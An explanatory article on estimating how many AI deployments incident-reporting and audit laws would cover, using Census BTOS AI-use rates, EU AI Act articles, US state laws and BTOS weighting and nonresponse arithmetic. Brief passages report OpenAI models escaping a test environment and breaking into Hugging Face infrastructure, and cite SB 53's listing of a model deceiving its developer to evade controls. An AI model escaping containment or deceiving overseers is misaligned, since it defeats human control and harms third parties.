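# Can business surveys of AI use estimate how many AI deployments an incident-reporting regime would cover?

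## What is being estimated, and why would a regulator want it?

The Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a voluntary survey of US employer businesses, every two weeks. One question asks whether the business used artificial intelligence in any of its functions during the last two weeks, and the use rate is the estimated share of firms that did. The use rate was 25.0% in early December 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs tracker described in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

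A regulator running an incident-reporting regime or an audit programme for AI needs a different number from the use rate. Such rules apply to particular uses of AI, and a firm may have none, one or several hundred. The regulator needs to know how many of these uses could go wrong in a way that someone would have to report. That number is the incident exposure, E. It is seldom available because, for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The use rate is updated every two weeks, but multiplying it by the number of firms in the country gives the number of firms that use AI, a quarter of the total, rather than E.

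BTOS is an establishment survey, meaning it measures the behaviour, structure or output of organisations rather than individual people. *Overview of the Special Issue from the Fifth International Conference* (Thompson, Phipps and colleagues, 2018) quotes this definition from an encyclopedia of survey methods. Organisations are harder to count than people because the units are defined in different ways. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) uses "establishment" for a single location, "firm" for a group of locations within one business, and "enterprise" for a group of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* limits a firm to those locations of a company that share an industry and a geographic area. On that definition, a supermarket chain with 300 shops is 300 establishments, a handful of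 firms and one enterprise.

Lichtenberg's article gives the 25.0% figure as a share of establishments, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) says that a business with sites in several states counts only once in the national total. Multiplying the rate by a count of locations would therefore inflate the estimate, especially for big chains.

### One tool, 500 employers

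Suppose a vendor develops a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and sells it to 500 employers. The vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A deployment is one AI system used by one organisation for one purpose, so this system has 500 deployments. If one employer also starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion, that new purpose brings the number of deployments to 501.

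In BTOS, each employer in the sample can contribute at most one "yes", whether the CV tool is its only AI system or one of forty. The answer also doesn't identify the tool, so 500 "yes" answers could come from employers using 500 different systems or all using the same one.

How many of these a regulator has to deal with depends on whom the law addresses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* notice (2025), the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, those in the categories to which the Act attaches its main duties, to report serious incidents. Under that rule, the CV tool adds only one company that must report, but a reportable incident could happen at any of its 500 deployers. A law that required every deployer to commission a yearly audit would produce 500 audits a year, while one that required an audit of each system would produce a single audit.

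Definitions of an incident also vary. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops common definitions for its members, calls actual harms incidents and potential dangers hazards. Its list of harms, which the blog beSpacific reprints, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human and labour rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) says that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, also accepts alleged harms and near harms. If the CV tool illegally marks down women and an employer rejects them on that basis, the event meets both definitions. If somebody notices the fault just before the rejections go out, the database could accept the case, while the OECD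 would call it a hazard. Reporting laws usually set a higher threshold and cover serious incidents. E counts the deployments in which an incident would trigger a duty to report, rather than the incidents themselves, so it can be very large even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

### Three jobs for the number

The first use of the estimate is staffing. An authority has to hire case handlers before the first report arrives, and to forecast the number of reports it needs an estimate of how many deployments could generate them. Where the law requires an audit of every deployment, E is the audit workload.

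The second is to serve as a denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of one the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. He argues that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as much AI may be in use. These explanations call for very different policies, and a regulator cannot tell them apart from the number of reports alone.

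BTOS shows how large the last effect could be. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a use rate of 18% for November 2025 to January 2026. The 25.0% rate, less than a year later, is nearly two fifths higher. Some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording, which since 19 October 2026 has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). If the whole rise were real and everything else stayed constant, incident reports would also rise by nearly two fifths, even though no system had become more dangerous.

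The people who run or study incident collections mostly acknowledge the limits of the data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, describes itself as a sample of public disclosures, not of deployed systems. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 incidents to company filings, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report incidents.

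Self-driving cars are the usual exception, because incidents can be divided by miles driven. But Lin, Guo and colleagues point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that the crash reports US manufacturers and operators must file with the federal road-safety agency aren't adjusted for exposure, so a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes. The mileage has to come from another source, such as California's vehicle department or the operators. One study that Lin and colleagues cite could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because it had a denominator of 7.14 million driverless miles. Nothing comparable exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy, the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake programs, halving the stars' value every 24 months.

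The third use of the estimate is to interpret a small number of reports. Twelve reports a year would be alarming if the regime covered 40 deployments, but if it covered 40,000, they would mean either that the tools work remarkably well or that hardly anyone is complying. Mengesha and colleagues list reading missing data as absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts. A new reporting regime is especially exposed to this problem because in its first years it has no earlier figures of its own to compare with.

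### From firms to deployments

The step from the survey's number to the regulator's can be written in one line:

E = Σᵢ Nᵢ × pᵢ × mᵢ × sᵢ

The estimate starts with firms sorted into groups, labelled i. In each group, the number of firms (N) times the use rate (p) gives the number of firms that use AI. Multiplying that by the average number of deployments in a firm that uses AI (m), and then by the share of those deployments that the law covers (s), gives the group's covered deployments. The total is the sum across groups. In the running example, the 500 employers are among the firms counted in N × p, and the CV tool adds one deployment to each employer's tally. Multiplying by s keeps the CV tool in the count if the law covers hiring, and removes the same employer's spam filter.

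The formula holds by definition, so a wrong answer can come only from wrong inputs or from inputs that count different things under the same name. BTOS supplies p, the use rate, and business registers supply N. The use rate contains no information about m or s, the two factors that can vary most, since p cannot exceed 100% but there is no upper limit on the number of AI systems a bank can run.

The formula sums over groups because the factors are correlated. Suppose there are 100 firms. Ninety are small, and 20% of those use AI, with one deployment each. Ten are large, and 40% of those use AI, with 20 deployments each. The total is 18 + 80 = 98 deployments. An analyst who has only the overall use rate, 22%, must choose a single value for m. The typical adopter is a small firm, so using its value of one gives a total of 22. Averaging the two values of m over all 100 firms gives 2.9, and a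 total of 64. Only the average over the 22 adopters, about 4.5, gives 98, and that average would be hard to calculate without going through the groups first. Similarly, s must be averaged over deployments, not firms.

Real use rates also differ by firm size, though less neatly than in the example. Willison's averages of six successive BTOS rounds, up to early October 2026, fall from 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees to 21.1% among those with five to nine, then rise to 23.3% among the smallest firms. The 18% use rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. If large firms also run more systems each, as seems likely, an estimate based on the national use rate and a typical firm's number of systems will be too low.

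Firms can also be grouped by industry, which affects both s and p. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported use rates in May of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. A law on credit decisions would fall mainly on finance and insurance, while a law on hiring would reach any firm that is hiring. BTOS leaves out some groups, including public administration. Yet McGregor (2026) described governments as "extensive deployers of AI systems" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US standards agency's workshop. A regulator whose law covers public bodies has to add a term for them and estimate their p from another source.

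Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur and rank the ways of estimating it by the strength of the evidence. They put direct measurement first, combining partial sources second, and expert judgement third. Their example of combining partial sources, a census of the population multiplied by a survey rate, has the same form as N × p. They recommend giving no estimate where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That limit is generous, but the plausible range for E could still exceed it if m and s are both little more than guesses.

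### From deployments to reports

To forecast reports, two more factors are necessary:

expected reports = E × incident rate × share of incidents reported

The incident rate is the average number of reportable incidents per covered deployment per year. Where it differs between groups, as it surely does between a CV tool and a system that controls a power grid, this product too has to be calculated separately for each group. Mengesha and colleagues, and Abraham and colleagues, find that every raw incident count mixes the same three quantities: the scale of deployment, the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and the propensity to report.

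Dividing the number of reports the authority receives by E gives the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents reported, and a better estimate of E cannot separate the two. A low result can mean that the systems are safe or that companies are not reporting incidents. A good estimate of E does let the authority notice when one industry files far fewer reports per deployment than another with similar tools, which helps it decide where to send inspectors. To find out whether incidents are rare or unreported, the authority needs a second source of data on them. Abraham and colleagues had one for self-driving cars, because they could check incidents covered in the media against the collision reports that California requires. Few other uses of AI have a comparable source.

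The number of reports can also differ from the number of incidents. The federal crash data sometimes contain several reports of the same crash, as Lin and colleagues note, so an authority has to remove duplicates before calculating an incident rate. If the CV tool's vendor ships a faulty update, all 500 deployments may go wrong in the same week, and the authority may receive one report from the provider or 500 from deployers, depending on whom the law requires to report. The formula gives an average over many years. When a few widely sold systems account for most deployments, the number in a single year could be far from that average, and an authority that staffs for the average would have too little work in some years and too much in others.

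One could also object to using deployments as the unit at all. Santoro, using hiring as an example, argues that the relevant denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, which nobody knows, rather than the number of companies that have adopted the tools. E is more detailed than a count of companies, but it still gives an employer that screens 50 applicants a year the same weight as one that screens half a million. This hardly matters for planning audits, since each deployment needs an audit however much it is used. But comparing the safety of two tools would require a count of decisions, even if the estimate of E were good.

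## What would a reporting or audit regime count?

E differs from law to law, because each law covers different AI systems, requires different people to report and sets its own threshold of harm. The EU AI Act has the broadest reporting duty, which will cover ordinary business software such as the CV tool. The US state laws on AI incidents mostly apply to a few companies that train the largest models. A survey of how many firms use AI can help estimate E under the EU AI Act but is nearly useless for estimating it under the state laws.

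### Serious incidents in the AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the latest changes marked. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

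The word "indirectly" extends the reporting duty to software that only advises people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so the employer considers only the remaining candidates. The draft also lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime as incidents or malfunctions, but a company has to report them only if they lead to one of the four harms.

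The definition uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for fundamental rights, so read literally it would make every discriminatory rejection reportable. The draft narrows this to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, since authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It doesn't define "large scale", which matters for E. An employer that hires three people a year could hardly commit a large-scale breach alone, but the same fault at 500 employers might amount to one. Most small employers' deployments drop out of E if authorities judge scale employer by employer, whereas all 500 stay in if they judge it for the system as a whole. The draft's examples describe systems and don't mention the size of the employer, which supports the wider reading.

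### One report or 501

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. This authority is the national body that polices products on sale. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the harm, and at the latest 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have the full facts may send an incomplete report first.

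Deployers also have a reporting duty. Under paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, which under the draft includes getting no answer for 24 hours, it takes over the provider's duties under Article 73.

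Any of the 500 employers using the CV tool may therefore have to notify the authority, in addition to the vendor's formal report, so 501 organisations could contact it. If a faulty update harms applicants in six countries, the vendor has to report to six authorities, and adding the national totals would count one fault six times.

### Two routes to high-risk status

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so s depends on what the Act puts in that class. One way a system can qualify is as a safety component of a product that comes under certain EU safety laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. These laws, listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. A component used solely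 for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The class would presumably exclude software that shortens the wait for a lift but include software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger.

A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk whatever product they come in, and the European Commission's overview of the Act mentions CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts the job advertisement. If a provider concludes that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, the system doesn't count as high-risk, but the provider must document that assessment and register the system. So s depends partly on companies' judgements about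 their own products, which is one reason estimates of the high-risk share are uncertain.

Both routes include embedded AI. An employer that buys HR software for payroll and also uses its built-in feature to rank job applicants is a deployer of a high-risk system, even if no one there thinks of the software as AI.

Several exceptions reduce either the number of deployments or the number of reports, and an estimate should keep these effects separate. AI in cars, aircraft and ships is excluded from E because Article 73 doesn't apply to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which have their own regimes. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including some based on Article 73, to the machinery rules by August 2028. AI safety systems in factory machines will still need to be counted, but under those rules.

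Medical devices stay in E, but the AI Act requires their makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. This lowers the number of reports per deployment but not the number of deployments. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

The scope of that last exception is unclear. Article 73(9) makes it depend on the provider's other duties. The European Commission's draft instead applies it to whole sectors, so that only rights breaches would be reportable for AI in electricity, water or road traffic. Its example of such a breach is a system that cuts power to low-income areas first. But a power company often buys its software from a vendor that has no such duties. Under the draft's reading, the vendor wouldn't have to report a blackout caused by its system, and few incidents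 would fall under the Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure failures. The wording of the article seems the better guide, but an authority forecasting its caseload should estimate it under both readings.

### When the duties start

The 2026 regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

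The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Yet Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, as is the deployer's duty in Article 26. The regulation doesn't spell out the consequence, but the natural reading is that Article 73 already applies but doesn't yet cover any systems. The amended Article 111(2) supports this reading. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only if its design later changes significantly. On this reading, E under Article 73 would be zero in December 2026, regardless of how many firms in Europe used AI.

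E also won't jump to its full value in December 2027. According to the European Union's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, coverage depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. Suppose the CV tool's vendor makes its first sale in November 2027 and the other 499 during 2028. None of the 500 deployments would count until the vendor significantly changed the design. A rival tool launched in January 2028 would count from its first customer. E will therefore grow as providers replace or redesign their products, and how fast it grows will depend on how authorities distinguish a significant change from a routine update. Software sold to public authorities is an exception, because its providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 however old the design is.

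No survey of AI users could supply this part of s, because few employers know when the first copy of their software was sold. Vendors know this date, so a regulator could get it by asking them.

Guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft came out on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. The draft is older than the amending regulation and partly out of date. For instance, it lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own *Serious incident guideline*, but that is also based on the 2024 version of the Act.

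### Reports that go to Brussels

Under the amended Article 75, providers of some high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, rather than to a national authority. This applies where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems for police, courts and financial institutions.

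So if the CV tool's vendor builds on a model that it licenses from another company, the vendor reports to the national authority. If the model's developer starts selling its own hiring tool, the developer reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the developer's home country. The employers who use the tool remain under national supervision, so their notices would presumably still go to the national authority. Reports about two tools with the same function can therefore go to different offices, and employers' survey answers wouldn't distinguish the two tools, even if the survey asked about hiring tools specifically.

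The AI Office also receives reports under Article 55, which applies whether or not a model is put to high-risk uses. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The unit counted under this duty is the model, so the count doesn't depend on how many businesses use each one.

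There are so few reporters that estimating their number is easy, but the regulator can still lack a count of incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The scope of the reporting duty is also disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. TNW points out that there may be a gap because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, while OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a research model it had never released. Models that companies use only internally could therefore cause incidents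 without being included in anyone's E.

### Audits have other units

An authority planning for audits needs a separate count. The Act requires a provider to do a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, so the CV tool would need one. Its vendor would carry it out, because outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. From 2 December 2027, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template, and that deployers will have to send their results to the market surveillance authority. If 40 of the CV tool's 500 customers were public bodies,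 the product would require 40 rights assessments, one conformity assessment and no outside audit, while all 500 deployments could produce serious incidents.

### American state laws

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a few of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

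SB 53's short list of critical safety incidents includes injuries or deaths resulting from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control over the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Biased hiring is not on the list, so if the CV tool ran on a frontier model and rejected every woman who applied, the statute would not require the vendor or the model's developer to report it.

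New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's. It covers large frontier developers, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is planned to take effect on 1 January 2027. For either state, a list of the companies that train frontier models would be a better source than any survey. Most companies would be on both lists, so adding the lists together would count them twice.

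Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, is much closer to the EU's approach. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. As passed, it requires a deployer that discovers its system has discriminated to notify the attorney general within 90 days, and developers have a similar duty. Most deployers must also complete a yearly impact assessment, but one assessment may cover several comparable systems, and employers with fewer than 50 staff can be exempt. The 500 employers with the CV tool could therefore all owe notices, but they would produce fewer than 500 assessments.

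The legislature later postponed Colorado's law to 30 June 2026, while the governor and others pressed for a rewrite. The 2024 text is therefore a useful example of a design, but it may not be the law in force in December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An estimate of E for any state should begin with the current text of its statute. New York City's rule that employers must have their hiring tools audited for bias also applies to ordinary users of AI.

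Federal reporting duties apply to particular products. Besides the crash reports on self-driving cars, federal rules require makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries, whether or not AI is involved. In 2025, Congress enacted no general duty to report AI incidents. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena still saw a need for better information-sharing requirements (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

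### Where a use rate helps

A firm-level use rate is useful when the law applies to firms because they use AI. Under Article 26(5) and the Colorado design, more adopters mean more organisations that may have to report, if their systems are in scope. Under Article 73, more adopters mean more covered deployments, but the number of reporters depends on how many companies sell high-risk systems. Under the model laws, the rate affects neither the number of covered deployments nor the number of reporters, although wider use of a model may well lead to more incidents.

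Another problem is that BTOS samples US businesses, while the broadest duty is European. A European authority needs a use rate and business counts for Europe, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs its own survey. The two populations overlap slightly because the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. An American firm that uses AI to screen applicants for its Dublin office could be covered, but its "yes" in BTOS would be indistinguishable from any other. BTOS would fit best in the United States, but the incident laws in California and New York don't depend on how many firms use AI. A design like Colorado's does, though it would require a use rate for that state alone.

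| Regime | Who reports | Unit counted | Is embedded AI covered? | What the use rate bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents; exposure is every in-scope deployment | Yes, if high-risk; not in cars, aircraft, ships or machinery | Covered deployments |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer, to the provider and authorities | Serious incidents that a deployer identifies | As for Article 73 | Number of reporters and covered deployments |
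| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incidents involving a model | The model is covered, whatever software contains it | Neither |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents involving a frontier model | Only through the underlying model | Neither |
| New York, RAISE Act (planned start January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Safety incidents involving a frontier model | Only through the underlying model | Neither |
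| Colorado, SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Developer and deployer | Discrimination by a system used for important decisions | Yes, if it is a substantial factor in the decision | Number of reporters and covered deployments |
| US federal crash reports | Manufacturer or operator of the vehicle | Crashes | Yes, the AI is part of the vehicle | Neither |

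## How does the BTOS produce its AI use rate, and what can its weights not correct?

The BTOS estimates the AI use rate from a sample of firms, about nine in ten of which don't answer. The Census Bureau therefore raises the weights of the firms that do answer so that they also represent similar firms that didn't. This nonresponse adjustment works well when the two groups differ only in state, industry or broad size class. It can't correct the rate if AI users are more willing to respond than non-users of the same size in the same state and industry, and the Bureau appears to have published no test of whether they are.

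### Who gets the questionnaire

The U.S. Census Bureau draws the survey's sample from its Business Register, a list of the country's businesses and their locations. The part of the register that the survey uses is called the sampling frame. According to the Bureau's June 2026 methodology document, the sample in use from July 2025 to July 2026 came from the 2023 register. The Bureau used newer files to remove businesses that had closed or didn't qualify, but the document mentions no step that adds businesses founded since. The Bureau replaces the whole sample every year, so the December 2026 use rate comes from a later sample, which was drawn from the 2024 register if the Bureau kept to its pattern.

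The BTOS covers businesses that have employees and receipts of at least $1,000, except those in a short list of excluded industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement Section B* puts the number of employer businesses at about 5.8 million. The yearly sample includes about 1.2 million of them, or one in five. Until September 2023, the survey left out companies with more than one location. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) explains that these companies are few but account for most US employment.

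Before sampling, the Bureau divides the frame into strata, one for each sector in each state, such as retail in Ohio. Four sectors, including mining and utilities, each form a single national stratum because splitting them by state would leave too few businesses. Within each stratum, the Bureau orders the businesses by metropolitan area and payroll and picks them at regular intervals down the list. It samples the same percentage of businesses from every stratum (proportional allocation).

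*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) notes that many other Census Bureau surveys give large businesses a higher chance of selection. In BTOS, a company with 25,000 employees has the same one-in-five chance of being selected as a café with four. This suits a survey of the typical business, but it produces few answers from the firms that probably run the most AI systems. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), BTOS received about 20,000 answers per round in late 2025, and 2.2% of them, or about 440, came from firms with 250 or more employees. Firms of that size employ 56% of the workforce.

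The Bureau divides the 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks. Each business therefore gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks, four or five times in all, and successive use rates come from different businesses. The first invitation is an email, or a letter if the Bureau has no email address for the business. All later invitations are emails. A business that had no email address on file and ignored the letter presumably gets no more invitations that year, though it would still count as a nonrespondent.

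Bonney and colleagues explain that each company gives only one answer because nearly all the email addresses the Bureau holds are for the company as a whole. When the Bureau asked large, complex companies whether they would supply a contact for each location, they said this would be a burden and they were unwilling to do it. One person answering for a chain of 300 shops therefore has to know whether anyone in the chain has used AI in the last two weeks.

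Answering is voluntary and unpaid. The Bureau discards answers that arrive after the two-week window closes. It doesn't edit the rest, so if a firm misreads the question, its answer goes uncorrected.

### From one answer to a weight

Each firm starts with a sample weight, which is the number of firms it would represent if everyone answered. A panel has about one in 30 of the country's employer businesses, so the sample weight is about 30. The Bureau then multiplies it by two nonresponse adjustment factors:

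final weight = sample weight × NAF1 × NAF2

NAF1 corrects for differences in response between states and between three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. For each combination of state and size class, the Bureau adds up the sample weights of all the firms it invited and divides by the total for those that answered. If the firms that answered hold a quarter of the total weight, NAF1 is 4. The Bureau calculates NAF2 the same way for each combination of sector and size class, except that it first multiplies the weights in the denominator by NAF1.

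Suppose the Bureau invites 400 firms with 5 to 19 employees, 100 from each of two sectors in each of two states. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Sample weight | Weight after NAF1 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Colorado | 100 | 30 | 30 | 150 | 120 |
| Retail, Colorado | 100 | 10 | 30 | 150 | 200 |
| Finance, Texas | 100 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 240 |
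| Retail, Texas | 100 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 400 |

In Colorado, 40 of the 200 sampled firms answered, so NAF1 is 5 and the weights rise from 30 to 150. In Texas, only 20 of the 200 answered, so NAF1 is 10 and the weights rise to 300. The 40 finance firms that answered have a total weight of 7,500, but the 200 finance firms in the sample represent only 6,000 firms. NAF2 for finance is therefore 6,000 ÷ 7,500, or 0.8. The 20 retail firms that answered have a total weight of 4,500 but should also represent 6,000 firms, so NAF2 for retail is 6,000 ÷ 4,500, or about 1.33.

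Now suppose that in each state, 40% of the finance firms and 10% of the retail firms say they use AI. That makes 18 users among 60 respondents, or 30%. The published rate is the total final weight of the firms that said yes, divided by the total final weight of all firms that answered the question. Here it is 3,000 ÷ 12,000, or 25%. The weights have corrected for finance firms answering twice as often as retailers.

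The correction for states is less exact. The Colorado firms' final weights add up to 5,600 and the Texas firms' to 6,400, although each should total 6,000, because the second factor partly undoes the first. A separate factor for every combination of state, sector and size would avoid this, but the Bureau decided against it because many of those cells would have fewer than ten respondents, which would make the factors unstable. The Bureau acknowledges in its document that the two factors don't correct for a sector that responds unusually well in one particular state, as finance does in Colorado here.

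The larger assumption is that within each row of the table, the firms that answered are as likely to use AI as the firms that didn't. Each Texas retailer that says yes adds 400 AI-using firms to the estimate. If the 90 Texas retailers that didn't answer were less likely to use AI than the ten that did, the estimated rate would be too high, and neither factor would correct it.

### What the standard error covers

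A different random sample would have given a slightly different use rate. To estimate how different, the Bureau uses a method called the delete-a-group jackknife. It divides the sample into ten groups, leaves one out and recalculates the rate from the other nine. Doing this for each group in turn gives ten rates, and the more they vary, the larger the standard error:

standard error = √[0.9 × Σ(p_g − p)²]

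Here p is the rate from the full sample and p_g is the rate without group g. Suppose the full sample gives 18.0%, and five of the recalculated rates are 17.9% and the other five are 18.1%. Each differs from the full-sample rate by 0.1 points, so the ten squared differences add up to 0.10, and the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The Bureau multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get a 90% margin of error, which here is about half a point either way.

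These numbers are invented but realistic. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of 20,000 answers gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points at a rate of 18%. Sampling error is therefore far too small to explain the rise in the use rate from 18% to 25.0% in less than a year.

The margins are much wider for large firms. With 440 answers and a rate of about 40%, the 90% margin is nearly four points either way. Averaging six rounds, as Willison does, covers all six panels and reduces the margin to about 1.6 points.

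The jackknife does not measure errors that affect all ten groups alike. If AI users are more likely than other businesses to respond, all ten rates will be too high by roughly the same amount, and the spread between them will be no wider. The Bureau warns that its standard errors "do not measure any systematic biases". It adds that the size of these biases is often unknown, because measuring them precisely would require special experiments or independent data.

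### Nine firms in ten don't answer

In the winter of 2023–24, the Bureau added questions on AI to the survey. About 16% of firms responded, which gave Bonney and colleagues some 164,500 responses to analyse. When the Bureau repeated the exercise two years later, the response rate was around 10%, with about 117,000 responses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In its supporting statement, the Bureau had expected at least 30%. Response rates can be much higher when the law requires firms to answer, as it does for the Bureau's Annual Business Survey. In 2018, that survey went to more than 850,000 firms and 69% responded, *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) reports.

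The true use rate is a weighted average of the rate among firms that answered and the rate among those that didn't:

p = r × p_R + (1 − r) × p_N

The response rate is r, p_R is the use rate among respondents, and p_N is the use rate among nonrespondents. BTOS measures r and p_R but has no information on p_N. With a response rate of 10% and a use rate of 18% among respondents, the result depends almost entirely on p_N:

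| Use rate among nonrespondents | Use rate among all firms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 12% | 12.6% |
| 18% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% |
| 100% | 91.8% |

Without any assumption about the nonrespondents, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 91.8%. Both extremes are implausible, but the width of the range shows how much the published figure depends on assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents. If 69% of firms had responded and the same 18% of them had reported using AI, the range would have been 12.4% to 43.4%.

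A smaller difference between respondents and nonrespondents would also bias the rate. If nonrespondents use AI at a rate of 12%, the published 18% is too high by 5.4 points. That error would be nearly 30 times the 90% sampling margin, which is about 0.2 points on 117,000 answers.

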